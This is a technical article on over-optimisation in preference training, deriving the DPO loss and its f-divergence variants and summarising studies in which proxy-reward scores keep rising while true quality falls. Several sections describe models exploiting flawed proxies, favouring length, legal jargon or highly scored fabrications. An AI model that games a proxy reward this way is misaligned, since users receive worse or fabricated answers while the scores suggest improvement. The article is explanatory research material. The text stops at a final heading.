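# Over-optimisation in preference training and the choice of divergence in DPO-style losses

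## Preference data, proxy rewards and the DPO loss

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text and collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. A learning procedure turns these judgements into a numerical score, and developers train the model to give answers that score well. Because the score only approximates quality, with enough training it can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

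The usual guard against over-optimisation is a penalty on distance from the model at which preference training began, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular training method since 2023, includes this penalty in its loss function. Some researchers think the KL divergence is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and replace it with another, such as the chi-squared divergence. The effect of this change is hard to judge without deriving the DPO loss, which takes a little algebra.

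### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference dataset is a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, a response that won and a response that lost. The judge may be a person or a strong language model, as Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) note in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. In the textbook set-up, both responses come from the reference model, which is the model that preference training starts from. This model has usually already learned to imitate good example answers. A pair might be two summaries of the same forum post, only one of which catches the writer's question. The triplet records which summary won, but not by how much.

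Getting from wins to scores takes an assumption about how choices come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a positive strength s, and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Write each strength as the exponential of a reward r, and this becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

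where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, describe an equivalent picture: each response has a fixed rating, random noise perturbs both ratings at the moment of comparison, and the higher total wins. So the better response usually wins, but not always.

People behave roughly like this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, reports a human study on summaries. Raters agreed with each other on 87% of judgements when one of the two systems was plainly weaker, but on 65% when the systems were close. A single recorded preference is therefore a noisy measure of the true reward, the quality that training is meant to raise but that nobody observes directly.

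The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, a property that DPO relies on. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

To estimate rewards from data, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of

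−log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)),

with y₊ the preferred and y₋ the rejected response (logarithms are natural throughout). Suppose the network currently scores two summaries at 1.2 and 0.4. It then implies a 69% chance that the first one wins. If the annotator did choose it, the pair adds 0.37 to the loss, and if the annotator chose the other, 1.17. Minimising the average over the dataset is ordinary maximum likelihood. The product is a reward model, and its output is a proxy reward. Near the kinds of response that annotators compared, it has data behind it. Elsewhere it extrapolates.

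### The KL-penalised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards higher scores. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y under the model in training and q(y) its probability under the reference model. The density ratio is t(y) = p(y)/q(y): a ratio of 3 means that the response has become three times as likely as it was. RLHF maximises, on average over prompts,

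J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

The term Σ p(y) r(y) is the average reward of the model's responses. Maximising it alone would put all probability on the highest-scoring response. The sum that β multiplies is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, which is the average of log t over the trained model's responses. The objective is therefore the average, over those responses, of the reward minus a penalty of β log t. At β = 0.1, a response that is fifty times as likely as under the reference model has a penalty of about 0.39.

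According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the output. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual and which makes DPO possible. Take the factor −β outside and merge the logarithms:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log{ p(y) / [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }.

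The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing by its sum, Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β), repairs that and defines a new distribution

p★(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of p★ the objective reads

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, p★).

Z does not depend on p, so the only thing left to choose is the KL divergence between p and p★. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence the best model is p★ itself: the reference model, with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). (This assumes that p can be any distribution whatever. A real network comes with a fixed architecture and can only approximate p★.)

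The strength of the reweighting depends on β. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| | Response A (reward 0) | Response B (reward 1) | Response C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
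| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 |

At β = 10 the model barely changes, while at β = 0.1 it writes C almost every time. That is fine if the score of 2 is correct. But if the reward model scored C wrongly, the small β makes the model give the wrongly scored answer almost every time, up from one time in ten.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, so the optimal policy's density ratio to the reference is at most exp(R/β). This is a weak limit, since with R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and a response that is rare enough and scores the full R comes close to it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this exponential bound as a point of comparison for the chi-squared penalty.

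### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for p★ is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[p★(y)/q(y)] + β log Z.

So if a model is optimal for some reward, one can read that reward off the model's own probabilities, up to the term β log Z. That term is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Substitute the expression for both responses in a pair and β log Z cancels:

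P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(β log t(y₊) − β log t(y₋)).

Nothing intractable remains. The last step is to put the model in training in the place of the unknown optimum and to fit it as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log t(y₊) − β log t(y₋)).

The DPO loss requires a fixed set of comparisons and the probabilities of each response under two models. Training uses no separate reward model and no text generated by the model being trained.

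Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response in a pair probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. Training begins with a copy of the reference model, so both density ratios are 1, the margin inside σ is 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives the preferred response 0.03 and the rejected one 0.02. The density ratios are now 1.5 and 0.5, and log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3 ≈ 1.10. At β = 1, the implied chance that the preferred response wins is 75%, and the loss is 0.288. At β = 0.1, the same probabilities give a margin of 0.11, an implied chance of 53% and a loss of 0.640.

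If annotators prefer one response three times out of four, then at β = 1 the loss on such pairs is lowest when the preferred response's density ratio is 3 times the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, this factor rises to 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. A smaller β therefore requires much larger changes in probability to fit the same preferences. A factor of 59,049 is very large for short answers but modest for long ones, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time). Over a hundred tokens, it comes to about 1.12 per token. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, where the corresponding factor would be 9.

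Each training step on a pair pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push is proportional to β and to the probability the current model assigns to the rejected response being the preferred one. In the example at β = 0.1, this probability is 0.47, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

### Why the implicit reward is still a proxy

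DPO does not train a reward model, but it still has a proxy reward that can be over-optimised. The quantity β log t(y) appears in the DPO loss exactly where a reward model's score appears in the reward-model loss. This quantity is the implicit reward, and a model trained with DPO assigns one to every response, including those no annotator saw.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this way of writing a reward loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function equals β log t for some model, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting DPO is therefore fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model in different notation. It learns from the same finite, noisy comparisons, which leave the same responses uncovered. DPO removes only the separate optimisation step. A model is by construction the optimum of its own implicit reward, so an error in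 the reward is already an error in what the model writes.

The 2023 paper left open how over-optimisation would show up in DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality, and found that quality declined much as it does in RLHF with a separate reward model. When they regressed log t on response length, length accounted for much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones. Length is a typical proxy feature, easy to pick up from comparisons and only loosely tied to quality. They also checked how often the implicit reward ranked a pair the way the annotators had. Among DPO models, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries.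 This is a correlation on one main task with an automated judge, so its weight is limited, but it is a reason not to treat a good fit to the preference data as evidence of good answers.

### Divergences other than KL

The KL divergence entered the derivation as one choice of penalty among many. It belongs to a family, the f-divergences, whose members all have the form

D(p, q) = Σ q(y) f(t(y)),

the average of f(t) under the reference model. The function f is the generator. It satisfies f(1) = 0, so that a response whose probability has not changed adds nothing, and the standard definition also requires it to be convex, which keeps the total from going below zero. Choosing f means choosing how much each density ratio costs. With f(t) = t log t, the q(y) in front cancels the one inside t, and what remains is Σ p(y) log t(y), the KL divergence of the RLHF objective. (Because the trained model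 comes first and the reference model second, much of the literature calls this one "reverse KL".)

The chi-squared divergence has the generator f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Huang and colleagues include the factor ½ and Wang and colleagues omit it, so a β of 0.1 in Wang's convention gives the same penalty as 0.2 in Huang's. A different generator gives a different DPO-style loss, in which the derivative f′(t), called the link function, replaces the logarithm.

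For ratios near 1 the two divergences are of similar size. They part company when training makes a rare response common. Take a prompt with two possible responses, and suppose that training brings one of them to a probability of 0.5. The cost depends on how rare it was under the reference model:

| Reference probability | Density ratio after training | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
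| 0.1 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.61 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 2.76 | 125 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 3.91 | 1,250 |

Each time the response starts out ten times rarer, the KL divergence rises by a little over 1, while the chi-squared divergence is multiplied by ten or more. This follows from their generators, since the KL divergence averages log t over the trained model's responses and the chi-squared divergence, apart from constants, averages t itself. Huang and colleagues state that the KL divergence is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, so a model that stays close in the chi-squared sense also stays close in the KL sense. No multiple of the KL divergence bounds the chi-squared divergence in the same way. In the bottom row the chi-squared value is already about 320 times the KL value, and that ratio grows without limit as the response becomes rarer.

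## What over-optimisation is and how it is measured

The proxy reward is mostly a guess for responses that are rare under the reference model. Training raises the probability of responses with a high proxy reward, including those rated highly by mistake. Over-optimisation begins when the effect of these mistakes outweighs the improvements, so that more training still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

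### The difference from overfitting

An overfitted reward model has memorised its training comparisons and ranks new pairs from the same source badly. Developers can detect this by testing the model on comparisons held back from training. Over-optimisation can occur even with a reward model that passes this test, because it later has to score responses from a different source, the language model in training, whose outputs drift towards whatever scores well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar distinction, attributing overfitting to training data that are too narrow and over-optimisation to using an external signal too much.

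An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 89.9% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are plain, 10% are good and 0.1% are fluent fabrications, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is right about the plain and the good responses but gives fabrications a score of 2. Out of a thousand random pairs from the reference model, about two set a fabrication against an honest response, and the reward model ranks only those two wrongly. A held-out test would find almost nothing amiss. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then gives:

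| | KL divergence | Share of fabrications | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Optimum at β = 0.3 | 1.75 | 17.5% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 4.17 | 58.3% | 1.56 | −0.77 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 6.86 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

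Every row uses the same reward model, and only the strength of the optimisation changes. The true reward peaks between β = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

DPO blurs the line between overfitting and over-optimisation because one network both fits the comparisons and writes the responses, but the two problems still differ in practice. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked the loss on held-out comparisons alongside the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's. Higher win rates went with higher held-out losses. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss, the standard remedy for overfitting, selected a worse model than was available.

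### A reward model in the role of the human

Detecting a decline in true reward requires measuring it throughout training, but collecting human judgements at every stage is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Querying the gold model takes little compute, so they could measure the "true" reward throughout optimisation.

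They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores are erratic on single prompts, but the average over many prompts rose smoothly and then fell as optimisation increased.

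On the horizontal axis Gao and colleagues put d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 responses costs 5.9.) With the starting model's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the gold score R:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

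The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n form using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold for very small d.

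The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve lies where its derivative is zero:

R′(d) = a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that distance, the bracket a − b log d equals b, so the peak gold score is b exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the distance is 2.72 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value there. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

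With made-up coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.5 or 0.4, the reinforcement-learning form gives:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.5 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.18 | 148 | −3.05 | 0 |

Lowering b by a fifth nearly triples the KL divergence at the peak. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, while under reinforcement learning a stayed nearly constant, so a larger reward model allowed more training before quality dropped. Because the peak depends exponentially on a/b, a small error in the fitted ratio gives a large error in the predicted stopping point.

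More comparisons also helped, though the effect did not follow a simple formula. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked pairs hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

### Why the curve turns down

Noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall, at least not noise of the simplest kind. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is x above average then has an expected true reward above average of

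x · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline in true reward must come from noise with a different distribution or from something else, and they expect the main cause to be responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better among the compared responses, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so far past the point where length helps.

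A divergence penalises distance from the reference model, so it can only help with errors that get worse with that distance. It does not help when the proxy misranks common responses, because that error is present from the start.

### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, using a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, penalised runs stopped moving away from the initial policy earlier, but their gold scores matched those of an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. The penalty thus acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without a measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two widened.

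If this held generally, the KL penalty would affect how far a model moves from its starting point, but not how it behaves at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how much the model changes at each update, and in their runs this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

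KL divergence is also an unreliable way to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain and the same eventual loss. A model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

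### Rise and fall under DPO, IPO and SLiC

The 2024 study of over-optimisation in DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, carried this plan over to training without a separate reward model. It compared three losses, which all depend on the margin m = β log t(y₊) − β log t(y₋):

| Method | Loss on a pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (m − 1)² |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − m) |

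The DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The SLiC loss is zero from a margin of 1 upwards, and the IPO loss rises again once the margin passes 1. Pythia models (open research models) of three sizes were trained with each loss at seven values of β, for one pass through 92,000 summary comparisons from Reddit's TL;DR data. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, with each pair in random order to cancel its bias towards one position.

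Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. The "quarter" is rough because the study evaluated only a handful of checkpoints per run, and a win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Still, the decline began long before any comparison was repeated in training, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

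The form d(a − b log d) also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't determine which of these two forms describes it better.

At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones, wrote worse summaries and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that the performance of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but they held the proxy reward model fixed while changing the language model. Under DPO the language model is also the reward model, so a smaller model means a weaker proxy, and in their 2022 experiments performance also began to fall early when the proxy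 was weak.

Performance declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. For the same β, IPO also ended at lower KL divergences, as expected from a loss that penalises margins beyond its target. Part of its advantage may therefore be that the trained model stayed closer to the reference model.

Models trained with DPO tend to write increasingly long answers, so Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length alone explains over-optimisation by adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate, and possibly made it worse.

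The training statistics were of little use for predicting over-optimisation. For both DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates; it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

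### Why offline comparisons leave the outcome open

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in DPO to how little the loss constrains the model. The usual explanation for RLHF, that a reward model misjudges the responses the language model produces during training, does not apply to DPO.

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, of which A and B are equally likely under the reference model. The dataset has two comparisons. In one A beat B, and in the other B beat A. The DPO loss on the two is

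−log σ(m) − log σ(−m), with m = β log t(A) − β log t(B).

The loss is at its minimum when m = 0, which means that A and B must be equally probable. It has no term for C, which nobody has judged. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98% and therefore nearly always writes C.

The KL penalty behind DPO does not rule this out, because every model is the KL-penalised optimum for some reward. The model that writes C 98% of the time is optimal for a reward that is very high for C, and that reward is consistent with every comparison.

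The argument also applies to real datasets, because each comparison constrains only one difference between two responses and there are far more possible responses than comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the comparisons leave some freedom among the responses they contain (conflicting preferences are enough), and every prompt has at least one response outside the data, then infinitely many models minimise the loss while putting weight on responses outside the data. The theorem does not show that training finds these models. Training starts at the reference model and stops after a while, and the network's architecture and the optimiser also affect where it ends up.

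A toy experiment tested whether training does go wrong, using a small recurrent network that makes a few three-way choices in a row. The network first learned to imitate three demonstrated paths, then trained on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that appeared in neither stage. Repeated DPO runs gave very different results, which is consistent with the idea that many different solutions satisfy the loss. However, a single comparison is an extreme case, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect is in a language model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

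### Measurements on newer models

The hump also appears in later models, though at different speeds. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO at β = 0.01 started with a win rate of 71.8% against the instruction-tuned model it was trained from. By the fifth epoch this had fallen to 53.2%, which made it only slightly better than the original model. The standard error on the 805 questions of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark is under 2 points, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

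Barla and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The win rate against the initial model rose over the first few epochs of DPO and then dropped markedly. The drop came much later than a quarter of an epoch, but the two timings aren't comparable because Barla and colleagues used other data and trained only small sets of added weights (between 0.5% and 1.5% of the model).

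Over-optimisation can happen quickly in reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes runs against a proxy trained to predict an expert model's numerical scores. The runs over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even though each round began with an updated proxy. Runs against a proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback were less prone to over-optimisation.

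A larger repeat of the gold-model experiment concerns how the safe distance depends on the amount of data, the question that the 2022 work left without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. Suppose that N of the responses in the comparison data are also possible answers to the prompt at hand, and let K be the KL divergence from the reference model. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at most

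√(2 · min{K, log(1 + N)}).

The bound depends on N because comparisons can at best identify the best of the N responses, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With N = 600, log N is 6.4, so a KL divergence beyond 6.4 cannot raise the bound. Doubling the data raises this KL limit by only 0.7.

For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted stored responses from a fixed language model instead of training one against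 the proxies, so their result extends the best-of-n half of the 2022 work more directly than the reinforcement-learning half.

The gap between the proxy and true rewards can widen without over-optimisation in the strict sense, which requires the true reward to fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a hand-made proxy that counted surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

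### The judge is a proxy too

All these curves plot scores from a model on the vertical axis. In the riddle example, the gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 but gave 0.55 to the best of 30,000 responses, a sentence about potholes that let water into their cavity and damage passing vehicles. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

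Language-model judges have known biases, especially towards long answers, so benchmarks often report a length-controlled win rate that tries to remove this preference. The correction can change whether training appears to have helped. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after offline DPO. GPT-4o, which had also supplied the preference labels for training, was the judge, and an older GPT-4 was the opponent. The raw win rate fell from 62.2% to 54.1%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 49.6% to 66.4%. The run therefore looks like a case of over-optimisation on the raw figures but a success on the corrected ones.

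## How a different divergence gives a different loss

In 2023 Wang and colleagues generalised the DPO loss by replacing the logarithm with the link function f′, and named the result f-DPO. It works only for some generators f, and not for that of the plain chi-squared divergence.

### From a general penalty to a general loss

For a fixed prompt, the objective becomes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)).

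Suppose that p maximises J and gives two responses, y₁ and y₂, some probability each. Move a small amount δ of probability from y₂ to y₁. The average reward changes by δ[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]. The derivative of q f(p/q) with respect to p is f′(p/q), so the penalty changes by βδ[f′(t(y₁)) − f′(t(y₂))]. If the reward rose by more than the penalty, the move would improve on the maximum, and if it rose by less, the opposite move would. The two changes must therefore be equal, which gives

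r(y₁) − β f′(t(y₁)) = r(y₂) − β f′(t(y₂)).

So the reward minus β f′(t) has the same value for every response that the optimal model can produce. Call this value λ. It differs from prompt to prompt, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes it. For the KL divergence, f′(t) = log t + 1 and λ = β log Z − β, which is the formula behind DPO. Most other generators give no neat expression for λ, but the loss doesn't need one. Like β log Z in DPO, λ cancels within a pair, and the loss on the pair is

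−log σ(β f′(t(y₊)) − β f′(t(y₋))).

Wang and colleagues first write the optimum with a normalising constant Z as a divisor, as in the KL case. This puts Z inside f′, where it cancels only if f′ is a logarithm. For other generators, that expression is not the true optimum. Adding 10 to every reward only shifts the objective by a constant, so the optimum should stay the same, but the expression changes. Their final derivation instead subtracts a constant, λ, from the reward.

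### The condition at zero

The argument relied on moving probability between two responses in both directions, which is possible only if both have nonzero probability. If the optimum gives a response zero probability, we can add probability to it but not take any away, so the equation becomes an inequality: the reward minus β f′(0) is at most λ.

To rule this out, Wang and colleagues assume that f is convex, that f′ has an inverse and that f′ is undefined at zero. Pipano and colleagues found the exact condition in 2026. For a continuous f with a continuous derivative at all t > 0, and with a limit of f′ as t tends to 0, the loss follows from the objective for every reward, reference model and β if and only if that limit is −∞. (They also cover generators without such a limit. If f itself is infinite at zero, the derivation works. If f(0) is finite, it works exactly when [f(t) − f(0)]/t has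 no lower bound near zero.)

For the first half of the proof, suppose f′ tends to −∞ at zero and some model gives a response no probability. Moving a little probability to that response changes the average reward at a finite rate but lowers the penalty at an unbounded rate. A small enough move therefore improves the objective, so the model was not optimal. For the second half, suppose f′ is finite at zero. Pipano and colleagues then construct a prompt on which one response has such a high reward that the best model gives it all the probability.

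This derivation doesn't require f to be convex. Convexity ensures that f′ increases with t, so a higher density ratio always means a higher implicit reward. Without it, two different density ratios can have the same implicit reward. Pipano and colleagues drop the convexity requirement and build a loss from the squared logarithm, designed to keep the probabilities of preferred responses from falling.

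### Five divergences

In the table, z stands for (r − λ)/β. Forward KL is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, so it runs from the reference model to the trained one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. Wang and colleagues use twice the standard definition.

| Divergence | f(t) | f′(t) | f′ as t tends to 0 | t at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
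| KL (reverse KL) | t log t | log t + 1 | −∞ | exp(z − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log t | −1/t | −∞ | −1/z, with z below 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | log(2t/(1 + t)) | −∞ | exp(z)/(2 − exp(z)), with z below log 2 |
| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | t − 1 | −1 | 1 + z, or 0 if that is negative |
| Chi-squared plus KL | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | t + log t | −∞ | W(exp(z)) |

The Lambert function W(x) is the number w that solves w exp(w) = x. Huang and colleagues show that W(exp(z)) lies between z/2 and z for z above 1 and behaves like exp(z) for z below 1. Under chi-squared plus KL, the density ratio therefore grows roughly in proportion to the reward for favoured responses and shrinks exponentially for disfavoured ones.

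When two responses to the same prompt have rewards that differ by β, the divergence determines how their density ratios t differ. Under the KL divergence, the higher-reward response has 2.72 times the ratio of the other. Under the chi-squared divergence, its ratio is larger by 1. Under forward KL, its reciprocal 1/t is smaller by 1, so the gap between the ratios depends on the lower one. If the lower ratio is 0.5, the higher is 1, and if the lower is 0.9, the higher is 9.

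This has a large effect on a rare response with too high a score. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, the proxy reward scores it 1 higher than every other response, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy under KL produces it about 2% of the time. Its probability is only about nine in a million under chi-squared plus KL, but 90% under forward KL and over 99.9% under Jensen-Shannon. For the last two divergences, f′ has an upper bound (0 for forward KL, log 2 for Jensen-Shannon), so a large enough lead in reward outweighs the penalty at any density ratio.

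Forward KL instead limits how far a response's probability can fall. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, every density ratio at its optimum is at least β/(R + β). With R = 2 and β = 0.5, every response keeps at least a fifth of its reference probability. This preserves variety but does little to prevent the over-optimisation of rare responses.

### A prompt with three responses

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 0.5. Solving for λ in each case gives:

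| Penalty | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| KL | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 |
| Forward KL | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.750 | 1.63 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.955 | 1.95 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 1.64 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.173 | 0.345 | 0.482 | 1.31 |

The last row shows how the formula works. The density ratios t are 0.347, 1.149 and 2.409, so t + log t is −0.712, 1.288 and 3.288. Subtracting half of each value from the corresponding reward (0, 1 or 2) gives 0.356 in all three cases, so λ = 0.356.

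These rows are not directly comparable, because the strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. For small changes, the penalty is close to β times ½f″(1)(t − 1)². The factor f″(1) is 1 for KL, forward KL and chi-squared, but ½ for Jensen-Shannon and 2 for chi-squared plus KL. Adjusting β to compensate gives (0.061, 0.126, 0.813) for Jensen-Shannon at β = 1 and (0.020, 0.272, 0.708) for chi-squared plus KL at β = 0.25, both much closer to the KL optimum than before. An experiment that swaps the divergence but keeps β fixed can therefore change the strength of the penalty as well as its shape.

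### Why chi-squared needs help

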